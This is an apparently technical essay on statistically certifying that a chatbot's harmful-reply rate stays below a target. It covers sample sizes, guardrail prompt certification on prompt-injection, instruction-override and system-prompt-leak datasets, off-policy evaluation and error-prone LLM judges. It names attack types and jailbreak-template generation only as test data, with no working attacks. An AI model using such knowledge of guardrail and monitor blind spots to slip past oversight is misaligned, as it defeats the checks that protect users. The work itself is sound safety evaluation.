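The table gives the sample size for each configuration. Testing 20 configurations takes either 59,900 labelled conversations in total or 20 times as many, depending on what differs between the configurations.

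If the configurations are filters that end a conversation when they block a reply, one labelled sample recorded without a filter can be used to test them all, as in conformal risk control. Testing a thousand settings then takes 99,000 labelled conversations in total. Running several filters over the same recordings takes some computing time but no further labels.

A new system prompt or model version changes the replies and may change the user messages that follow, so each such configuration needs its own conversations and labels. Testing 20 system prompts at 59,900 conversations each takes about 1.2 million conversations, and testing 100 prompts takes 7.6 million, or 76,000 each.

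An early application to chatbots had a much looser target. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, on 3,500 user messages. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies scored no more than 0.05 for toxicity, and chose the most helpful prompt among those that met this limit. The prompt with the best helpfulness score overall did not meet it. Generating the replies probably takes most of the computing in this method. A program scored all 70,000 replies, so no person had to label them. Even if all 3,500 replies generated with one prompt had been harmless, a test with a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts could have certified only that the harmful rate was below about 0.17%, which is about 17 times the running target.

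When each configuration needs fresh replies, choosing first and certifying afterwards usually takes fewer conversations. The developer could try 20 prompts on 5,000 conversations each, pick one, and test it alone on 29,956 new conversations. This takes about 130,000 conversations instead of 1.2 million, and needs no correction because the final sample played no part in the choice. But 5,000 conversations give only a rough estimate of a prompt's harm rate. A prompt with ten times the target rate would almost certainly produce some harm in them, while a prompt exactly at the target would produce none 61% of the time. The developer also gets only one attempt at certifying the chosen prompt.

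### Rewriting a prompt after a failed test

All these corrections assume that the developer wrote the list before seeing the results. In practice, a developer whose filter fails will look at what got through and improve the filter. Suppose three harmful conversations out of 29,956 pass a filter, and the developer adds a rule that blocks exactly those three. The filter now lets no harmful conversations through on this sample, but its true failure rate has hardly changed. A Bonferroni correction for two filters doesn't help, because the developer made the new filter to fit the sample.

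The developer can still reuse the sample if very little information comes back from it. Suppose a colleague keeps the recordings and labels, and replies only "pass" or "fail" to each filter. The developer may submit up to 20 filters and stops at the first pass. Since only a "fail" leads to another filter, the developer could have written the whole sequence in advance. The list is therefore in effect fixed, and the usual 59,900 conversations are enough to test it.

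A developer who keeps testing after a pass, perhaps to find a filter that blocks fewer harmless replies, must correct for every filter the search could reach. Each pass or fail can lead to a different next filter, so 20 tests allow for about a million different filters. The Bonferroni correction then requires about 168,600 conversations with no harmful reply. That is nearly three times as many as for a fixed list of 20 filters, but far fewer than the total needed to draw a fresh sample of 59,900 for each test.

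### A study of guardrail prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies both approaches to a kind of filter called a guardrail. The guardrail in the paper is a general-purpose language model with a system prompt that tells it to answer "block" or "allow". It gives no score to set a threshold on, so the developer controls it by rewording the prompt. The aim is to allow as many harmless inputs as possible while limiting the miss rate, the share of malicious inputs that the guardrail allows.

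The first procedure, CPS, generates a fixed list of 20 prompts from training examples, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each on a separate certification set, and applies a Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts that pass, it picks the one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs.

CRISP, the adaptive procedure, writes new prompts during the search. In each of 20 rounds, it can reword a certified prompt to allow more harmless inputs and an uncertified one to catch more attacks. It takes the examples for this from the training set, and consults the certification set only through a method called Guess-and-Check:

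- It first computes an upper bound on the miss rate from the training set. If this is above the target, it rejects the prompt without using the certification set.
- Otherwise, it computes a second bound from the certification set. If the training bound is higher, it reports that bound, so the search learns nothing more than that the check succeeded.
- If the training bound is not higher, it reports a rounded result from the certification set and records a failed check.

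The error probability available for each check falls with the number of earlier checks and with the number that failed. The proof uses the tree of every prompt that CRISP might write, for every possible series of answers. This tree is fixed before anyone consults the certification set, which only determines the branch that the search follows. Jawad and colleagues set the error probabilities so that they add up to at most δ over the whole tree.

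They split each of four datasets into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing, and set δ to 0.10. The last column below gives the lowest miss rate that CPS could certify with 20 prompts if one of those prompts missed nothing.

| Dataset | What the guardrail should block | Training / certification / test examples | Malicious examples in certification set | Lowest certifiable miss rate |
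|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Commands hidden in outside text | 600 / 1,800 / 597 | 903 | 0.6% |
| Deepset | Direct attempts to override instructions | 132 / 397 / 132 | 149 | 3.5% |
| SPL | Replies that leak a system prompt | 93 / 278 / 92 | 140 | 3.7% |
| SID | Replies that disclose private data | 599 / 1,798 / 597 | 889 | 0.6% |

The experiments on BIPIA and Deepset used two guardrail models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, for 12 settings in total. CPS certified a prompt in 8 of them and CRISP in all 12. The experiments on SPL and SID used only the 30% target, and both procedures certified a prompt. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test set.

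CPS failed for different reasons on Deepset and BIPIA. Both Deepset failures were at the 10% target, where a prompt could pass only if it missed at most 5 of the 149 malicious examples (3.4%). A larger certification set might have helped there, but probably not on BIPIA, where CPS failed with GPT-5.4 mini at both the 10% and 20% targets. At the 20% target, a prompt could miss about 16% of the 903 malicious examples and still pass, but all 20 prompts missed more than that.

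CRISP has a higher success rate, but its prompts can block more harmless examples. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at the 10% target, its prompt allowed only 58% of the harmless test examples, while the CPS prompt allowed 84%. CRISP also can't reuse the certification set many times when there is little data. On Deepset, which has 58 malicious training examples, it can make at most four checks at the 10% target before even a prompt that misses none of the 58 is rejected on its training bound.

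Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them at the 20% target and in all 50 at the 30% target. No certified prompt exceeded its target on the test set, although the guarantee allowed about one in ten to do so. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets.

### From a miss rate to a harmful-reply rate

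A miss rate of 10% sounds hopeless next to a target of one in ten thousand, but it is a share of the malicious cases only. For a filter that checks replies, the overall rate is a product:

harmful-reply rate = rate before filtering × miss rate.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 would be harmful without the filter. If the filter misses 10% of these, the overall rate falls to one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, the developer needs to test the filter on only 29 harmful conversations, provided it catches all of them, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05.

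The formula is less exact for filters that check what users write, as on BIPIA and Deepset. The model may still refuse a malicious message that gets past the filter, which makes the true rate lower than the product. But the model may also answer an innocent message harmfully, and the miss rate doesn't include those replies.

To find 29 harmful conversations in ordinary traffic, where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the developer has to judge about 29,000, nearly as many as the earlier 29,956. Changing the rate before filtering doesn't help. If one conversation in 100 were harmful, the filter could miss at most 1% of them. Checking that would take 299 harmful conversations, and finding those would again mean judging about 29,900. When harm is rarer, the developer needs fewer harmful examples but has to judge more conversations to find each one, and the two effects cancel.

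The developer also has to show that the rate before filtering is as low as one in 1,000. If that rate is estimated from the same sample, it has its own margin of error, and the two bounds have to share the 5% chance of error. With 2.5% for each, the developer would need about 48 harmful conversations, all caught by the filter, which would take a sample of about 48,000 conversations. Counting the harmful conversations that get past the filter, without estimating the two rates separately, then needs fewer conversations.

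The split saves work only when harmful examples are available from another source. Suppose the developer judges 10,000 ordinary conversations and finds ten harmful ones. The 97.5% upper bound on the rate before filtering is 0.00184, so the miss rate must be at most 5.4%. To show that with 97.5% confidence, the developer needs 66 harmful conversations, and the filter must catch all of them. If the developer can get those 66 easily, the certificate needs about a third of the usual number of conversations.

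### Synthetic examples as a substitute

A language model can write 66 harmful conversations in minutes, but the calculation assumes they are drawn at random from the harmful conversations the service would produce without its filter. If the synthetic examples leave out some kinds of harm, the developer could test any number of them without learning how the filter handles those kinds. Suppose the examples cover 80% of real harm, and the filter catches all of that but misses the other 20%. The developer would measure a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 20%. If the rate of harm before filtering is one in 1,000, the rate after filtering is twice the target.

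Such gaps are likely because the people who build a filter and the people who write its test cases tend to think of the same attacks. Synthetic examples also often come from a few templates, so sixty-six variations on ten ideas may carry little more information than ten independent examples. Similarly, many conversations from one user may amount to only one independent example.

The SPL dataset in the guardrail study had 496 examples before filtering. Of these, 300 came from a public collection, and Jawad and colleagues made the other 196 with Promptfoo, a tool that generates attacks. The generated attacks fall into three categories and use known jailbreak templates and encodings. Two people checked the labels, which makes the labels more likely to be correct but gives little information about how often real attackers use each kind of attack. Good test results can't show that either, because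 the certification and test sets are random parts of the same dataset. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate.

Zollo and colleagues tested a bound when the mix of messages changed in the opposite direction, from ordinary to hostile. Ordinary messages gave an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity score. On messages written to provoke harmful replies, the observed median was 0.00083, slightly above the bound. Correcting for the changed mix gave a valid bound of 0.0154, but this was nearly 19 times the observed value. The correction used 40,000 scored messages and about 39,000 unscored ones from the new mix.

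Synthetic examples are more useful for finding faults. If the filter misses several, the developer learns of a weakness without waiting for a user to find it. For the certificate, the ten harmful conversations from real traffic are better evidence than the 66 synthetic ones, but even with no misses among those ten, the developer can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

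## Why a lower bound on average return does not limit rare harm

A developer whose service is already running may have millions of recorded conversations, many rated by users. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, have developed ways to predict from such records how well a new model would do before anyone runs it. Some of these methods offer "safety" or "no harm" with 95% confidence, but most of those only put a lower limit on an average. A model can have a good average while doing far more harm than the target allows.

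### Judging a new model from old recordings

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are its replies. The logging policy is the model that produced the recorded conversations, and the target policy is the new model. Each conversation's return is its total reward, which here is a user-satisfaction score from 0 to 1.

A plain average of the recorded returns describes the old model. To describe the new one, the developer multiplies each return by an importance weight, which is how many times likelier the recorded replies are under the target policy than under the logging policy. Suppose the old model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and the new model does the reverse. Users rate short answers 0.6 and long ones 0.9. A recorded short answer then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a long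 one has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average over the recordings is

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.84.

This is exactly the new model's mean return, although the old model's own mean is only 0.66.

In a conversation with several replies, the weight is the product of the ratios for each reply. The users' messages cancel out if users respond to the same conversation in the same way whichever model they talk to.

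Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned these weighted returns into a lower confidence bound on the new policy's mean return. This is difficult because a product of ratios can be enormous. In one of their tests, a standard problem in which a program drives an underpowered car up a hill, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 recorded runs was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The mean return cannot be negative, yet Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and an empirical Bernstein bound gave about −130,000.

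They clipped the weighted returns, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. Clipping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154.

They also tried the method on a simulator built from a large company's website data. A policy chose which kind of advertisement to show each user over 20 steps, and the return was the number of clicks. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. With two million recorded users, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. This is the right calculation for an advertiser, who cares only about the total number of clicks.

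### "Safe" as no worse on average

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used this bound to decide whether to replace a policy. They call an algorithm safe if it has at most probability δ of returning a policy whose mean return is below a chosen baseline, usually the estimated performance of the existing policy. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the recordings to choose one promising candidate, then tests it on the rest. It returns the candidate if the lower bound is at or above the baseline, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

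On the car problem, the method found improvements with 900 recorded runs using the clipped bound, and with 400 when it also used cross-validation to choose the candidate. Approximate bounds needed less data than the clipped one. In every experiment, the share of policies it wrongly accepted was below 0.6%, within the 5% allowed. However, the guarantee covers only one round of testing. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the paper's claim about repeated rounds. If each round allows an error probability of δ, the chance of accepting at least one worse policy over k rounds is at most kδ, not 2δ. For 20 model updates tested at 5% each, this upper bound is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

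The definition is still in use. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes safe policy improvement as adopting a new policy only if it can be certified to outperform a baseline with high probability. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models that draw N replies and send the one with the highest score. Its rule sets N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement in average value is positive. The paper calls this a "no-harm guarantee", where harm means a lower average value. A model could satisfy this guarantee if it pleased most users slightly more but gave a few of them instructions for making a weapon.

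Other recent work estimates the same kind of average without calling it safety. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates a new language model's mean score from a small number of human labels on an older model's replies. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on recorded runs and uses it to estimate the expected return of a new agent (a language model that acts through tools). *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses recordings of only 23 sessions and does not claim to estimate the value of whole conversations without bias. Even if all 23 sessions had been harmless, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that the recorded coach's rate of harmful sessions was below about 12%.

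A method closer to the certificate comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores learned from people's preferences. Safe RLHF learns two scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises the training as maximising the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, returns the trained model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is within the limit. Unlike the off-policy methods, HC-RLHF tests replies written by the new model, so it needs no importance weights.

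### From a mean return to a harmful-reply rate

To see what a lower bound on the mean implies about harm, we can start from three premises:

1. Every return is between 0 and 1.
2. Every harmful conversation has a return of 0.
3. The mean return is at least L. The developer knows this with 95% confidence.

The mean is highest when every harmless conversation scores 1, and it is then 1 − p. So L can be at most 1 − p, which means

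p ≤ 1 − L.

If L = 0.90, up to 10% of conversations may be harmful, which is 1,000 times the target rate. The premises do not support a stronger conclusion, because a mean of 0.90 could come from a model that is harmful in one conversation in ten and perfect in the others, or from a model that is never harmful and always scores 0.90.

To certify that p is at most 0.0001 this way, the developer would need L to be at least 0.9999. Real satisfaction scores are rarely that high. If harmless conversations score 0.80 on average, even unlimited data would show only that p is at most about 0.20.

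The second premise is also doubtful for user ratings, because a user who asks how to make a poison and gets a working recipe may rate the conversation highly. If harmful conversations can score 1, a high mean does not limit p. To get a limit, the developer would have to override the user's rating whenever the judge found harm, so the judge would still have to assess the conversations.

Comparing the new model with a trusted baseline doesn't help. Suppose that a developer considers replacing the current model with a new one:

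| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-reply rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Average return of harmless conversations | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mean return | 0.79999 | 0.80919 |

The new model has a higher average return than the current model, but it gives harmful replies 100 times as often. Its rate of harmful replies is ten times the target, while the current model's is a tenth of the target.

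Suppose the developer runs the new model for 30,000 conversations, and the returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the mean is 0.2/√30,000, or about 0.0012, and the 95% lower bound will be close to 0.807. The new model therefore passes a test for safe policy improvement almost every time. Yet about 30 of the conversations are harmful, so the zero-failure test, applied to the same sample, would reject the model with near certainty. Averaging loses this evidence because it combines the 30 zero returns from harmful conversations with 29,970 returns that vary for other reasons.

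Rare harm is hard to detect from a fall in the mean, even if the new model is otherwise no better. If harmless conversations average 0.80, a harmful rate of 0.001 lowers the mean by 0.0008, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.0012. A rate exactly at the target lowers it by only 0.00008, and the developer would need about 17 million conversations to make the 95% margin that small. Even then, the developer would have to know the average score of harmless conversations to four decimal places, since a slightly friendlier tone could raise the mean by more than the harm lowers it.

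### Penalising harm heavily

The calculation so far treats a recipe for poison as no worse than a conversation the user found useless. A developer could instead give each harmful conversation a return of −10,000. Harmful conversations at a rate of 0.0001 would then lower the mean return by about 1, more than the full range of ordinary satisfaction scores.

The penalty makes harm matter more to the mean, but it also makes the mean harder to bound. Returns now run from −10,000 to 1, and Hoeffding's margin is proportional to that range. For 30,000 conversations at 95% confidence, the margin is

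10,001 × √(ln 20 / 60,000) ≈ 71.

If the sample contains no harm and averages 0.8, the lower bound on the mean is therefore about −70. The mean can be at most 1 − 10,001p, so this bound shows only that p is below about 0.0071. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the harm labels gives almost the same limit. Doubling the penalty would also double the margin, so the limit on p would barely change.

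An empirical Bernstein bound does better, because the variance in a clean sample is small. The lower bound on the mean is about −2.07, which gives

p ≤ (1 + 2.07) / 10,001 ≈ 0.0003.

This does limit harm, but the rule of three gives a tighter bound, 0.0001, from the same 30,000 conversations. With the penalty and the Bernstein bound, the developer would need about 108,000 clean conversations to reach the target, instead of 29,956. The penalty is so large that the satisfaction scores hardly affect the result, so the developer is in effect counting harmful conversations with a less efficient formula.

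Student's t-test, which HC-RLHF uses, gives a much higher lower bound, but that bound is invalid here. The test estimates its margin from the spread of the sample, and a sample with no harmful replies does not include the penalty. If such a sample has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound is about 0.798, which would imply a harmful rate below about 0.00002. But a model with a true harmful rate of 0.00003, and so a true mean of about 0.5, has about a 41% chance of producing no harmful replies in a sample of 30,000. A bound that should hold in 95% of samples is therefore too high in at least 41% of them.

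In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the t-test was conservative, but the weighted returns had a long tail of rare high values. A sample that misses those values makes the lower bound too low, which is harmless. A heavy penalty for harmful replies creates rare, very low returns instead, and the bound is too high when the sample misses them. Thomas and colleagues warned that the t-test can exceed its stated error rate, and called algorithms that depend on it "semi-safe".

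Penalties are still useful in training. HC-RLHF subtracts a multiple of the harm cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple as training proceeds. A model trained this way may well do less harm, but the developer has to measure the reduction with a separate test.

### Giving harm its own return

A simpler remedy is to drop satisfaction from the calculation and set the return to 1 for a harmless conversation and 0 for a harmful one. The mean return is then 1 − p, so a lower bound of 0.9999 on the mean certifies that p is at most 0.0001. If the developer samples conversations from the new model itself, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the best lower bound, and certifying this limit again takes 29,956 conversations, all of them harmless.

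Several methods keep harm separate from other goals. *SNPL* (2025) selects a policy using one goal, such as engagement, and computes a lower bound for each of several guardrail measures. It returns the baseline policy unless every guardrail's bound is above zero. A developer could make the share of harmless conversations one of the guardrails.

A separate score limits the rate of harm only if it counts harmful conversations. HC-RLHF's cost is instead an unbounded number, learned from people's judgments of which of two replies is more harmful. A cost above zero means a reply is classed as harmful, but the test limits the average cost. Suppose 97% of a model's replies have a cost of −10 and 3% have a cost of 20. The very harmless replies offset the harmful ones, so the average is −9.1, well below zero.

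When Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small open models, the cost model classified between 97% and 99% of the replies as safe. HC-RLHF produced fewer harmful replies than Safe RLHF, which is consistent with the guarantee on the average. But 1% to 3% of its replies still counted as harmful, at least 100 times a target of one in 10,000.

To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times with an error probability of 10%, and it never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. A procedure that failed one time in ten would get through 30 independent trials without a failure only 4% of the time. But the runs resampled the same data, so they provide less evidence than independent trials would. In another experiment, they reserved 4,000 examples for the safety test. If they had counted harmful replies instead of averaging costs, and found none, they could have put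 an upper bound of about 0.00075 on the rate of harmful replies.

### Importance weights for harm

Giving harm its own return works well for conversations with the new model. With recordings of an old model, the weights cause trouble again.

Suppose that at each turn the old model writes in one of two styles, each half the time, and the new model uses the first style 75% of the time. The ratio is 1.5 for a reply in the first style and 0.5 for one in the second. Over ten turns, a conversation entirely in the first style has a weight of

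1.5^10 ≈ 58.

Such a conversation is therefore 58 times as common with the new model as in the recordings. If these are the conversations that turn harmful, a harmful rate of 0.0001 in the new model corresponds to a rate of about 0.0000017 in the recordings. To rule out a rate of 0.0001 in the new model with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 1.7 million recorded conversations without any harm.

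If no weight exceeds W, the new model's harmful rate is at most W times the old model's, and the size of a clean sample must be about 29,956 × W. The developer cannot assume that harmful conversations have ordinary weights, because the new model may be worse precisely where it differs from the old one.

Real language models are much harder to compare than the models in this example, because the ratio for a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a conversation has ten replies of 200 tokens each, and no token is more than 1% likelier under the new model, the weight could still be as high as 1.01^2,000, or about 440 million. The sample would then have to contain about 13 trillion conversations. Xiang and colleagues add that developers often cannot compute the weights, because the probabilities of replies are not available for many commercial models. In their simulated example,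 where the two policies overlapped little, nearly all the recorded samples had a weight close to zero, so the weighted correction had almost no effect.

If the old model cannot produce a certain harmful reply, no number of recordings will contain it, and the estimated harm from that reply will be zero however often the new model gives it. The old model may be unable to describe a synthesis route that the new one can describe, and many services set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero.

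*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows in an appendix that its lower bound remains valid when replies are missing in this way. Returns are never negative, so the missing replies could only have raised the new policy's mean. An upper bound on harm may be too low, however, because the missing replies could only have added harm. Clipping causes the same problem by lowering the estimated amount of harm, when a certificate needs an estimate that errs upwards.

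A developer can instead get an upper limit on harm by putting a lower bound on the weighted share of harmless conversations and subtracting it from 1. Missing replies then raise the limit. If 1% of the new model's conversations contain something the old model would never write, the weighted share of harmless ones can't average more than 99%, and the limit on harm can't fall below 1%. But this approach needs many recordings even when no replies are missing. The weights average 1 over all possible recordings but not in any particular sample, and the developer has to keep this random variation below 0.0001. In the two-style example, the weights have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the developer would need more than two billion recordings (by the normal approximation).

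*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with large weights by changing the policy instead of the formula. It starts from a policy known to be safe and caps the likelihood ratio between the new policy and the safe one. With a cap of 2 for a whole conversation, the new model can cause at most twice as much harm as the old one, and about 59,900 clean recordings of the old model would be enough to certify the new one. However, the new model has to stay close to the old one. Over ten turns, a cap of 2 allows an average ratio of at most about 1.07 per turn.

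Learned simulators and comparisons by meaning avoid importance weights, but they do not supply the missing evidence about rare harm. Xiang and colleagues give more weight to labelled replies that are similar in meaning to the new model's replies. This suits a quality score that changes gradually between similar replies, but harm can change abruptly. A dangerous recipe that works may be almost identical in meaning to one that lacks a crucial step. A learned simulator is also unlikely to reproduce a kind of harm that is absent from the recordings it was trained on.

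These methods come from settings such as medicine and advertising, where trying out a bad policy can be harmful or expensive. A chatbot developer can usually test the new model privately, with testers or another model writing the users' messages. This test requires no weights, only 29,956 conversations that are all free of harmful replies, but the messages may differ from those of real users.

### Measures of the worst conversations

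Instead of averaging over all conversations, a developer could average over only the worst ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does this. At the 5% level, it is the average return of the worst 5% of conversations. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on average cost don't account for heavy tails and rare catastrophic events, and they propose ways to control measures like CVaR. Some of them also worked on HC-RLHF, which provides a guarantee about an average.

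CVaR makes harm easier to detect. In a sample of 30,000 conversations, the worst 5% are 1,500 conversations. Suppose the harmless ones among them have an average return of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A harmful rate of 0.001 puts about 30 conversations with zero return in this group and lowers its average by about 0.006, while the standard error is 0.0026 or a little more. The effect on the mean of all conversations was smaller than its standard error. At the target rate, however, the group contains only about three harmful conversations, which lower its average by 0.0006, less than a quarter of the standard error.

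CVaR can show definitively whether the harmful rate is below a target only if its level matches that target. If harmful conversations score zero and harmless ones score at least 0.1, a harmful rate of 0.01% or more means that the worst 0.01% of conversations are all harmful, so CVaR at that level is zero. If the rate is lower, CVaR is above zero. A positive lower bound on CVaR at the 0.01% level would therefore certify that the harmful rate is below 0.01%, but estimating an average over the worst one in 10,000 conversations would take at least as much data as counting the harmful ones.

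*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) applies CVaR to toxic replies. A filter blocks replies whose toxicity score is above a threshold, and the method keeps adjusting that threshold. The loss is the highest toxicity among the replies that pass, as rated by a second scoring program used in place of a human judge. This can limit how severe the worst outputs are during use, which is different from holding the rate of harmful conversations at a fixed level.

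Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of cost rather than only their averages. In their sense, one model's costs dominate another's if the model is at least as good at every level of severity. A model that met this condition exactly would exceed the threshold for harm no more often than the reference model. But if the reference model is harmful in 1% of conversations, the new model may be too. The developer would also have to confirm the comparison at the rarest levels of severity, where a sample contains the least data.

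In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) bound the entire distribution of returns under a new policy by bounding, for every value, the probability that the return is at or below it. These bounds give limits on the mean, the median, CVaR and anything else that depends on the distribution, and all the limits hold simultaneously. If a harmful reply has a return of 0 and any other reply has a return above 0, the probability of a return at or below 0 is exactly p.

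For conversations with the model itself, the standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed and true shares differ by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every value of the return. To bring this margin down to 0.0001 at 95% confidence, the developer needs

n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.0001²) ≈ 184 million conversations.

The number is so large because, as with Hoeffding's inequality, the margin has to be wide enough for a share of about a half and does not narrow for a share of 0.0001. With 30,000 clean conversations the margin is about 0.0078, so the bounds still allow 0.78% of conversations to be harmful. Any lower bound on CVaR at the 0.01% level computed from these bounds would be zero, whatever the data.

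When the data were recorded under an old policy, importance weights break this inequality's assumptions. Chandak and colleagues instead choose several values of the return, compute a confidence interval for the share of returns at or below each one, and divide the error probability among the intervals. Because this share never falls as the value rises, the intervals also limit the shares at values in between. The method works only if the old policy has a reasonable chance of producing anything the new one might, and the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. In the experiments, limits on quantities that depend heavily on the tails, such as CVaR, needed more data than limits on the median.

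Separate intervals let the developer bound the rate of harm more tightly than the rates of other returns. With conversations from the new model and an exact binomial bound on how often the return is zero, dividing the 5% error probability equally among ten values would leave 0.5% for harm, and the developer would need about 53,000 conversations without harm. Assigning the whole 5% to the bound on harm brings the number back to 29,956.

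## When the judge makes mistakes

So far, we have treated the judge's labels as correct. Reading 30,000 conversations is a lot of work for people, so developers often use a language model as the judge. This judge will miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. Let p now be the rate of truly harmful conversations, meaning those that careful human reviewers would label harmful.

The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of truly harmful conversations that it flags, which is one minus the miss rate used earlier for filters. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 1 − f.

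### What the flags measure

The share of conversations that the judge flags is

flagged rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose p equals the target of 0.0001, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The flagged rate is then 0.00008 + 0.0009999, or about 0.00108. Out of 30,000 conversations, the judge flags about 32, of which only about 2 are harmful.

The raw flag rate therefore can't certify a rate of 0.0001. Even a harmless model would get about 30 flags, which give a 95% upper bound of 0.00136, nearly 14 times the target. Judging more conversations would only bring the bound down towards 0.001. A harmless model would reliably pass the zero-failure test only if the false-positive rate were far below the target.

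A person can read 32 flagged conversations in a day and dismiss the false alarms. The rate of confirmed harm is then p × s, which is still lower than p because nobody has read the conversations that the judge didn't flag. A judge that flagged nothing would make any model look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of language-model agents handling transactions that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Medical screening has the same difficulty because, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, doctors usually apply the confirming procedure only to people with at least one positive result.

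### A bound that allows for misses

If r is the rate of confirmed harm, then r = p × s, so p = r/s. The developer can put an upper confidence bound on r and a lower confidence bound on s, and divide:

p ≤ (upper bound on confirmed harm) / (lower bound on sensitivity).

As before, the two bounds share the error probability δ, and an equal split gives each 2.5%.

To bound the sensitivity, the developer runs the judge on conversations already known to be harmful. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% would catch 17 in a row with probability 0.8^17, or about 2.3%. Catching all 17 therefore shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the sensitivity is at least 80%. The upper bound on confirmed harm then has to be 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, which takes

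ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.00008) ≈ 46,100

conversations with no confirmed harm.

| Sensitivity to show | Harmful examples, none missed | Conversations, no confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 73,800 |
| 80% | 17 | 46,100 |
| 90% | 36 | 41,000 |
| 95% | 72 | 38,800 |
| 99% | 368 | 37,300 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge wrongly flags about 46 of the 46,100 conversations, so people still have far less to read than they would without it.

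A judge that catches every example may still have a sensitivity below 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this by carrying the uncertainty about sensitivity into its corrected result, even where the scorer missed nothing. A good judge may also miss an example. A judge with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 42% chance of catching 17 out of 17. Allowing one miss raises the number of examples needed to 26. With 48 examples and four misses allowed, that judge has a 91% chance of showing a sensitivity of at least 80%. Similarly, one confirmed harmful conversation raises the number of conversations needed from 46,100 to about 69,600.

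An equal split isn't always the most efficient. With 4% for the conversations and 1% for the sensitivity, the developer needs 21 examples and about 40,200 conversations, which is four more examples but about 5,900 fewer conversations than with an equal split.

The method is also more conservative than necessary when both samples are clean. A judge with low sensitivity will probably miss one of the 17 examples, and a judge with high sensitivity will probably flag a harmful conversation if the model is above the target. Multiplying the chances that each sample is clean shows that a model above the target passes with probability at most about 1%, whatever the sensitivity. If a developer committed in advance to certify only when both samples were clean, they could use 17 examples and 29,956 conversations and keep the error probability at 5%. But one miss or one confirmed harmful conversation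 would then end the test, while the general bound works with any counts.

The division assumes that reviewers never dismiss a correct flag. If they dismiss one in ten correct flags from a judge with 80% sensitivity, the judge and reviewers together catch 72% of harmful replies. The developer can allow for this by mixing the known harmful examples in with the ordinary conversations, without telling reviewers which they are, and counting an example as caught only if the judge flags it and a reviewer confirms the flag.

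### Where the harmful examples come from

The bound on sensitivity assumes that the examples are a random draw from the harmful conversations in the distribution D. At the target rate, people would have to read about 170,000 conversations to find 17 harmful ones, nearly six times the 29,956 they could have read to certify the model without a judge. Harmful conversations that the judge has already flagged can't be used to estimate its sensitivity either, because it caught all of them by definition.

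Developers therefore take examples from elsewhere, such as an older model, user complaints, or testers who try to provoke harm. A complaint usually concerns something a user recognised as harmful, so the harm is likely to be easier for the judge to detect too.

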